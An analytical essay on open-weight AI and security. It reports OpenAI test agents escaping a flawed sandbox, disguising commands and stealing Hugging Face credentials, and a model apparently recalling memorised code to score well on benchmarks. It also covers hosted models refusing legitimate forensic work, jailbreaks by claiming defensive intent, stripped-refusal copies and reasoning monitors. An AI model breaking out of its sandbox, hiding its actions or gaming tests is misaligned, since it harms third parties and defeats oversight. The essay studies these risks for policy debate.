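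The software around the model also affected its behavior. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The model's tendency to attack could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the standing instructions and harness from OpenAI's products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. In a hypothetical case where 600 of 1,200 agents would otherwise have attacked, about six still would, and one successful agent can share its method with the rest.

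OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who investigated in June let the test continue.

The intrusion depended on both a flawed sandbox and the agents' conduct. A secure sandbox would have contained the agents, and they would not have attacked it if they had stopped when the task seemed impossible. OpenAI was responsible for both. Hugging Face could fix only its own systems, and it would have needed to make the same repairs whoever had broken in.

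Publishing the prototype's weights would have done little to prevent any of this. OpenAI found the behaviour in training records, messages and logs, none of which comes with a weight release. Publication would also have given everyone a model with unusual hacking ability and no working filters. Because OpenAI held every copy, it could stop all use of the prototype by 25 July and lock the weights away. But the case supports the July letter's warning that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Hugging Face could see that a model was attacking it but had to wait for OpenAI to reveal which one.

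### What GLM-5.2 contributed

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. To find out what the agents had done, its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including many commands that the agents had disguised. They first tried leading closed models behind commercial APIs, but the models refused much of the work. Hugging Face's later report identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

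The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. A log of an attack contains the attacker's own commands, so a request to explain it looks much like a request for help with an attack. The cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, quoted by the think tank CEPA, says that attackers and defenders take the same first steps when they examine a network.

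To investigate the intrusion, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), staff used a compressed copy of the model, published under Nvidia's name, to decode the disguised commands, and built a tool for reading through the agents' activity. Language models also helped them reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials involved. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

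Running the model locally meant that no provider could refuse the work or suspend the account. It also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, under Hugging Face's control, but only for the work done with GLM-5.2, because the staff had already submitted attack data to the hosted models before they switched. The episode therefore supports the letter's claim that defenders need capable models of their own. It is not evidence that outside scrutiny makes models safer, because the staff got these benefits without anyone having to inspect the weights.

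Some accounts also credit GLM-5.2 with a role in containing the intrusion. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* states that Hugging Face used the model to analyse the agents' actions "and contain the intrusion". Soni and Singh, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the company used it to "rein in" the agent. Hugging Face's own disclosure describes the containment separately from its use of the model. Its staff closed the flaws in the dataset software, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and tightened the rules on what could run on its servers. They could have done all of this without an open-weight model.

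The analysis probably made that work more thorough. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the team eventually recovered, because the agents had disguised the rest. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials it could read, many stolen ones might have kept working. But the company had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution, so it did not depend entirely on having a complete list.

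### What should defenders conclude?

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, three days after the open letter, while the White House was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models (Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026)). The alliance lists more than 120 founding members, including Microsoft, Hugging Face and JFrog, and plans to develop and share open security tools. Its founding argument relies heavily on the intrusion. The alliance argues that closed tools failed a defender when speed mattered most, so defenders need advanced models that they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. It concludes that blanket restrictions on open models would weaken defence.

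The argument is sound with respect to the refusals. But the alliance also accepts in its founding post that an agent's security depends on identity, permissions, logs and the other software around it, as well as on whether its weights are open. That describes the intrusion better than the post's own summary, because Hugging Face needed both an open-weight model to read its logs and correct permissions to limit the damage.

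In its disclosure, Hugging Face advised defenders to find a capable model that they can run on their own machines, and to test it before an incident. It added that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, went further in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. He argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, wanted American companies to stop restricting tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. That would mean loosening restrictions on closed models, which does not require publishing weights.

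Delangue has also said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who heads the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this claim overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Attackers have the same freedom from a provider's control. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers were discussing ways around GLM-5.2's restrictions weeks before the intrusion. One simple method was to tell the model they wanted to protect a company from attack. An honest defender would say the same thing, so a provider cannot rely on what users say about themselves.

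*Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, proposes that providers check such statements instead. A defender's request would include verifiable evidence of who was asking, where the logs came from, and what the analysis was for. The provider could then relax its safeguards for that task alone. OpenMined concedes that the proposal might not have prevented the intrusion, since it addresses only the refusals.

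Verified exceptions would let defenders use the strongest closed models without giving attackers the same freedom. But the exceptions would have to work even while an intruder was inside the defender's systems. The agents stole credentials from Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform, along with a key that let them create new valid credentials. An intruder with that much access might pass as the security team. A provider could reduce this risk by vetting defenders in advance and confirming unusual requests with a known person through a separate channel.

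OpenAI already runs a programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the intrusion. Earlier membership might have prevented the refusals, at least from OpenAI's models. But the provider would still decide who qualifies, and the logs would still go to an outside company, which in this case was also the source of the attack. A defender who needs to keep the evidence private therefore has a reason to run a model locally.

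### How far does the case generalise?

In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models harmed another company although nobody outside OpenAI had their weights, and hosted models failed a legitimate defender. One case is enough to disprove a claim that such things never happen, but it doesn't show how common they are. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

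The forensic work is harder to generalise from. Hugging Face showed that GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, but its disclosure does not compare the model with a closed one that would not refuse, or with a smaller open one. Without those comparisons, we cannot tell how much Hugging Face gained from open weights and how much from avoiding refusals. The company also had powerful machines and staff who work with open models every day. The housing charity has neither, so it might learn more from a vetted hosted service than from a model it cannot run.

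Most of the evidence comes from the two companies involved. CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. After Hugging Face's July report, noze pointed out that no independent forensic analysis had confirmed it. Wijk and colleagues had six days and concentrated on how the agents behaved. METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies address the cause, which could take weeks or months (The Decoder).

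## Does open release help defenders more than attackers?

Hugging Face's staff could analyse their attack logs with GLM-5.2 because no provider could refuse the request. Nor can a provider refuse a criminal who downloads the same model. The signatories of the July letter believe that open release helps defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's site that the opposite seemed at least as likely. The answer depends largely on how fast defenders can repair the flaws that models find, and on whether attackers had equally good models anyway.

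### What a developer can no longer do

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor how the model is used, ban a customer or withdraw the model, as the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people with the weights can often reverse easily.

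This training has gaps even when nobody tampers with it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit but stated no bad intent, and it refused none. CAISI did not test altered copies, so it treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

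Altered copies of open models appear quickly. In late August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper version of GLM-5.2's successor. According to jyn's *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026), about a week later a group was offering a copy with the refusals removed. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reported that several such versions were circulating by the end of September. The number of copies matters less than the number of exposed servers would, because anyone who can find one working copy can use it.

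A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on such text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Earlier methods, which developers apply after pre-training, had achieved less than a tenth of that resistance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

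Filtering is more durable than refusal training because a model that refuses a question may still contain the answer, while a filtered model has to learn it. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt, so a search tool might supply what the filter had removed. Their models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and larger models may be better at inferring the missing information.

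Filtering pre-training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Much of the most dangerous biological knowledge is in specialised texts, but a model that understands code well enough to repair it also understands a lot about breaking it. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training, during which its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Filtering the pre-training data would not have affected that later training. Amodei mentions another possible approach, training models in modules, which AE Studio and Anthropic have researched, but he presents it as promising but unfinished.

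### Marginal risk

The marginal hacking risk of a release is the expected harm from hacking with the release minus the expected harm without it. The result depends on what attackers could already do with their own skills, existing open models, and closed models whose safeguards they can evade. It also depends on how many attacks defenders prevent by using the new model.

As an invented example, suppose 200 criminal groups can already build exploits for up-to-date software, and each breaks into ten organisations a year. That is 2,000 break-ins a year. A new open model raises the number of capable groups to 500. If defenders change nothing, there will be 5,000 break-ins a year, so the marginal harm is 3,000 break-ins a year.

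But defenders can download the model too. If they use it to find and repair so many flaws that each group manages only three break-ins, the total falls to 1,500, which is 500 fewer than before the release. At four break-ins per group, the total is unchanged (500 × 4 = 2,000), so defenders have to reduce each group's break-ins by 60% to keep the total from rising.

If 400 of the 500 groups already had access to an equally good model, there would be 4,000 break-ins without the release. Defenders would then need to cut each group's break-ins by only 20%, from ten to eight, to keep the total from rising. The more access attackers already have, the less defenders need to achieve for a release to be worthwhile.

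If another company would have published an equally capable model two months later, the first release is responsible for only two months of additional harm. It therefore matters how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI regards the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. One of its two measures of the gap was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation and cryptography. Their difficulty ranged from suitable for a technically minded beginner to suitable for someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6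 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier.

The other test is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also have no active defenders, so they are easier to attack than a well-protected real one. Combining the two tests gives a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

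The open models were also cheaper to run, at their developers' advertised prices:

| | Cost of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model | About $1.19 |

On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Low prices help both small software projects that want to scan their code and criminals who want to try again after a failed attack.

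CAISI used other methods and reached a similar conclusion, judging GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be close to that of Opus 4.6. One of its tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. For each vulnerability, the model gets a flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% of the available marks, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

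More recent estimates fall in the same range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models using an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from several hacking benchmarks. Lyptus Research measured the length of the tasks each model could complete, based on how long they take a human, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

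| Source | Open models | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks combined | About 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Length of task | About 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

Lyptus Research also found that the length of the tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A gap of 5.7 months therefore means open models can complete tasks about half as long as those the leading closed models can complete.

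Barry and AISI used different methods, so Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months does not mean that the gap has grown since AISI's tests. *How far behind are open models?* describes a bias that could make such gaps look too long. The first model to reach a given score has often had a little luck, and benchmark teams usually test more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to get the lucky result. The post also distinguishes how long ago a closed model was as good as today's best open model from how long it will take for an open model to match today's best closed one. Defenders would rather know the second, but AISI warns that its figures do not predict it.

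### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but planned to hold back the weights for two weeks. The company thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it wanted more time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Before the release, only selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early (noze's *GLM-5.3*), so the partners had an 11-day head start.

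Z.ai reported that its model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on ExploitBench. The company also said it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium to high severity, while Axios reports more than 1,000 as critical or high.

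Z.ai presented the release as helping defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote, offering to scan open-source projects for flaws. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to customers of a few closed models. They also describe the safeguards Z.ai had added: systems that screen requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights.

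Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), compared with 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

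Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so readers have reason to be careful with its conclusions. But independent tests also found that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment from 17 September that ranked it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security company Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks, some with several dependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

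Irregular also found a reason to distrust some benchmark scores. In a separate test, the model had to find vulnerabilities that researchers had inserted into open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they reviewed, the model used some code it remembered from training, which makes an inserted change easier to spot. High scores on tests that use well-known code may therefore overstate how well a model would examine unfamiliar code. That is less reassuring for well-known open-source software, which attackers often target.

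Other open models had caused less alarm. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 in July and found that it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. Open models released only a few weeks apart can evidently differ a great deal in ability, so we can't infer much about the danger of GLM-5.3 from K3's results.

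The best-known reply to Anthropic's report came from Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models. In early October he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that although its weights had been public for more than a month, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have been more or less fine, with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

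Later that month, developers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He added that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software.

The small number of publicly attributed attacks in the first six weeks is weak evidence of safety, because victims usually cannot tell which model an attacker used and an investigation can take months. Black October's wave of disclosures is also weak evidence of harm from open models, because researchers use closed models to find flaws too, and a defender may have found a disclosed vulnerability before attackers exploited it.

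### Can defenders repair flaws fast enough?

A model that finds flaws favors whoever acts first. A defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, test it and get people to install it, while an attacker needs only one useful target that is still unprotected.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this race on the Firefox browser. Firefox is open-source, so its developer, Mozilla, publishes fixes in the code before users get them in the next update, a delay called the patch gap. A published fix shows where the flaw is, but working out how to exploit it used to take a lot of time and skill.

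The researchers had GLM-5.3 look for Firefox exploits using only information that was public when each version came out. For each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Setting up and testing the experiment cost more than $100,000, but after that each successful attack cost about $1,000. The researchers allowed 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12.

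Suppose a fix is public for seven days before users receive it and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. Users are then exposed for five days. If Mozilla kept the fix private until a day before the update, the attacker would not finish in time. Ament and colleagues recommend this kind of delay, along with faster updates. The delay would reduce openness for a few days, which counts against the claim that openness always helps security, though users would still get the source code.

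The experiment also helped defenders, because the researchers reported an unpublished flaw that Mozilla then fixed in its 27 October update. The attacks on the latest versions of Firefox combined this flaw with one from the patch gap, since the browser's protections stopped a single flaw from giving access to files. As Lambert points out, an attacker would also have to get people to visit the malicious page.

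Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them. Le Fil IA reports that in Anthropic's tests, the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. The two results could both be right if the tests set different tasks, since exploiting a flaw in a prepared test environment may be much easier than breaking into the current release of Chrome.

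Ament and colleagues' results suggest that whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more depends on the system, though the researchers make no claim about the overall balance. Browsers have paid security teams and update themselves, so their developers can use the same models to find flaws early and get fixes to users within days. The housing charity's inference server has no paid security team and does not update itself. Some exposed Ollama servers were still running versions with a serious flaw from 2024, and a faster way to find and exploit flaws mainly helps intruders against servers like these.

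Amodei's argument is most persuasive in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Defenders can't protect a population as quickly as they can patch software, so they would still be slower than attackers even if they had the same model.

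It is harder to say whether current open models create this danger. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the results show that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than the American models, but not that it would help anyone make a weapon.

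Amodei does not call for governments to ban open weights. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worries most that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, whether or not they publish them. He therefore wants limits on chip sales to China and action against companies that train models on large quantities of a competitor's outputs.

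For misuse, he proposes mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as intended, and he thinks they would have to apply worldwide, including in China. One advantage of this proposal is that it treats the balance between attack and defence as something to measure in each field. But the tests have to do more for an open model, because they need to allow for what people will do to it after release, including further training. If testers miss something in a closed model, its developer can add a safeguard later. AISI notes that its own tests probably slightly understate what open models can do, because it did not try to improve their performance.

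### Would attackers have had access anyway?

Attackers can already use closed models to some extent. They can pretend to be security researchers, use stolen accounts, or send requests through an exposed server that has someone else's API key. How well this works depends on the provider's checks. Ament and colleagues attacked Firefox using GLM-5.3 through hosted services and described the work as a security exercise. None of the providers stopped them, including Z.ai, the model's developer. Better checks might have blocked them. But because the weights are public, a criminal blocked by one host could try another or run the model privately.

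Supporters of open weights also reply that withdrawing access affects only a provider's own customers. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic take its strongest models offline after someone found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how severe the jailbreak was. About two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to restore one of the models, Mythos 5, to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, many of them defenders (SecureWorld's *Alert*). In the meantime Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, so criminals could still download a model while defenders who relied on Anthropic had lost theirs.

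This is a good argument against relying on withdrawal alone, but its strength depends on how closely the alternatives match the withdrawn model. GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. It solved 39.3% of CAISI's CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult hacking puzzles, while Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. An attacker who had to use GLM-5.2 in June because they could not get Mythos Preview therefore had a much less capable model. By late August, GLM-5.3 could build exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, so withdrawing Mythos Preview would have denied attackers much less.

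Restricting access to a model can give defenders time to look for vulnerabilities before attackers can use the same model. In the 140 days between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the organisations with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. These flaws still had to be repaired, but if Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have looked for them from the first day. However, Anthropic chose who got early access. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project could easily have been left out, and GLM-5.3 may be the first model of this ability that such a person can use.

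The claim that attackers had access anyway is also weakest for the first open model to reach a new level of ability. Before GLM-5.3, no open-weight model could match Mythos Preview at building exploits, so Z.ai could not argue that criminals were already downloading an equivalent. The next developer to publish a model of similar ability can make that argument, because GLM-5.3 is now available to everyone.

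## Does open release spread power?

A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project can download GLM-5.3, but may not be able to afford the chips to run it and has no say in what Z.ai trains next. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguish four goals that people who want to democratise AI may have: wider use, wider development, wider sharing of the profits, and wider influence over how society governs AI. Releasing the weights affects each goal differently.

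| Goal | What a download changes | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The developer can't refuse a user or cut one off | The user still needs chips and technical skill, or a host |
| Development | Anyone can fine-tune the model | Training a new one still costs a great deal |
| Profits | Other companies can build products on the model | They still have to pay for chips, and sometimes for a licence |
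| Governance | People decide what to do with their own copies | The developer decides what to train and whether to release it |

Seger and colleagues treat sharing models as only one method of democratising AI, and they warn that the four goals sometimes conflict.

### What does it cost to run a downloaded model?

A model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot AI publishes in a four-bit format. Each parameter takes half a byte, so the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 18 H100s (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5).

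In practice it needs more. The format adds a scaling number for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, probably because some parts of the model use more precise numbers, and that is enough to fill 20 chips. The server also needs working memory for every conversation in progress, and a K3 conversation can run to a million tokens. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips with fast connections between them.

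A model with 14 billion parameters needs about 7 gigabytes in a four-bit format, so it can run on a good laptop. In November 2026 Willison described running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. Its 27 billion parameters would take up 13.5 gigabytes in the same format.

People who don't own suitable chips can rent them. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that price for actual deals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. By late November, Nvidia's newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour and its B300 $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At the cheap end, Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median advertised price of $1.06 for the oldest group of chips. At these prices, renting chips around the clock would cost roughly:

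| Model and hardware | Chips | Per hour | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 14-billion-parameter model on an older chip | 1 | $1.06 | $9,300 |
| K3 on H100s, with no working memory | 18 | $49 | $432,000 |
| K3 on one server of B300s | 8 | $87 | $760,000 |
| K3 on Moonshot AI's recommended minimum, using B200s | 64 | $609 | $5.3 million |

The last figure is especially uncertain. Sarı found a median advertised price of $5.45 for the newest group of chips, which includes a cheaper gaming card. At that price, the 64 chips would cost about $3.1 million a year. None of these figures includes the cost of staff to maintain the server.

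K3's design also makes it wasteful for a small organisation to run alone. The model consists largely of 896 sub-networks, called experts, but each token uses only 16 of them plus some shared parts, which together hold 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4%. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded on the chips. An organisation running K3 only for itself would leave those chips idle most of the time, whereas a host can keep them busy by serving thousands of customers.

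Suppose the housing charity has ten caseworkers who each use a million tokens a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 2.5 billion tokens. If the charity rented 64 B200s for itself, it would pay more than $2,000 per million tokens. AISI paid about $0.46 per million tokens for the smaller GLM-5.2, and at that rate the charity would pay $1,150 for the year. Its requests might cost more to process than AISI's, but even at ten times the rate it would pay $11,500.

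The charity would therefore be much better off buying access to a large open-weight model from a host than running one itself. But it would then depend on that host. Databricks, which offers Kimi models to its customers, reserves the right to suspend access immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach of its terms. If a small model is good enough for the work, the charity could avoid this dependence by running it on its own computer.

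### Who can build the next model?

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a model truly belongs to its users only if they have the weights. Otherwise, a company is lending it to them under its own rules. If AI becomes central to the economy, he thinks open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

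A yeoman was a farmer who owned his land, and the comparison works fairly well for using a model. Someone who has the weights can keep using the model, alter it and use it for purposes its developer dislikes. The comparison works less well for developing models. Alexander recalls that in 2016 he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they assumed that anyone with the published algorithms could become a leading AI developer. They did not yet know how much compute training would need. Today, he writes, people with an open-weight model can use it "but not improve upon it".

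That claim is too strong if "improve" includes adapting a model to a task. Many people fine-tune open-weight models, and the charity could probably make a small model better at housing law this way. But few could use K3's weights to train a successor that is better overall. Training one would take far more compute than running K3, as well as data and methods that the weights don't include.

Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asks who will pay for that training. Open-source software depends largely on labour that programmers choose to donate, he writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026). Training a model also takes a great deal of hardware and electricity, which volunteers cannot supply by donating their time. Even Olmo 3, a far smaller model than K3, took $2.75 million of compute.

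Some open-weight developers may have saved money through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American companies accuse several Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. If they are right, Artzi argues, the makers of closed models have covered much of the cost of the open ones. He notes that others doubt the accusations because of the timing or because they think distillation is less effective than the accusers claim. The possibility matters to the argument about power because an open model trained on a closed model's outputs can free customers from relying on the closed developer, but building its successor may still require that developer to keep spending.

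### Who profits?

Artzi thinks commercial interests have taken over the debate about open weights. He goes through the main parties in turn:

| Party | Its interest, according to Artzi |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Free competitors threaten their very high valuations |
| Nvidia | It sells chips to many companies, none of them strong enough to design its own |
| Hugging Face | Its business is a platform for sharing models and data |
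| Academic researchers | Open models are a lifeline for their work, including Artzi's own |
| The US government | The current open models weaken America's industrial lead |
| China | Open models probably serve its industrial policy, though outsiders cannot tell how far the state directs or subsidises the developers |

Artzi is also suspicious of gestures from supporters of open release. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face proposed that OpenAI settle by providing $100 million for what looked to Artzi like a gift to Hugging Face's own platform. He argues that a gift in the true spirit of open source would not have been tied to one platform.

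Artzi discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind, and he deliberately does not discuss Google. Google sells closed Gemini models, releases open-weight Gemma models and rents out computing power, so it could earn money whether customers prefer open or closed models. Despite his suspicions, Artzi accepts that a variety of models may reduce the concentration of power, and that models small enough to run on people's own devices may protect their privacy and independence.

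Moonshot AI has tried to keep a share of the profits from its releases. The July 2025 licence for its earlier model, Kimi K2, required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name, according to Willison. For K3, the company requires a separate agreement with hosts that take in more than $20 million a year. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Large hosts therefore have to negotiate with the developer, much as they would over a closed model.

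The stricter terms make commercial sense. Chinese cloud companies had begun selling cheap coding subscriptions that ran on open models, according to an industry commentary on BestHub, a site for software developers. These subscriptions undercut the models' makers, who hoped to earn money from their APIs. A developer that spends heavily on training and then lets every rival host the result for free may not be able to pay for the next model. But each restriction that protects its income also reduces competition among hosts, and that competition is one of the benefits of publishing the weights.

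### Can openness entrench large companies?

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness alone does not break up the concentration of power in AI. They agree that it can make systems more transparent and that it lets people reuse models and build on them. But besides a model, an AI business needs data, the labour of people who prepare that data, software frameworks for building models, and compute. A few large companies control much of this.

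An earlier version of the paper by Widder and colleagues described these resources as "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). They object to people applying the promises of open-source software to AI as if the two had similar costs. A programmer with a laptop can rewrite and test a small open-source program but cannot retrain a large model.

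Some critics argue that openness can strengthen the companies that already dominate. When outsiders build on a company's free model or framework, they improve tools the company uses and add to the pool of workers who know them. Most of those outsiders then rent compute from a large cloud provider. If their products succeed, they often have to reach customers through a large company's platform as well. The company can also cite its free releases when it asks lawmakers for lighter regulation.

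The rental prices above support the claim that open release leaves the concentration of compute, data and distribution largely in place. The further claim that open release makes this concentration worse needs evidence about what companies do after a release. Three developments in 2025 and 2026 are relevant to one claim or the other.

Meta had done more than any other large company to popularise open weights with its Llama models. On 8 April 2026, it launched Muse Spark, its first closed model, across Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* reports that Meta published neither the weights nor a paper on the model's design.

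Widder and colleagues' argument fits this well. Meta could stop publishing its best work whenever it chose, and its apps immediately gave the new model an enormous audience. Developers who had spent years building on Llama had no comparable way to reach people and no right to the next model.

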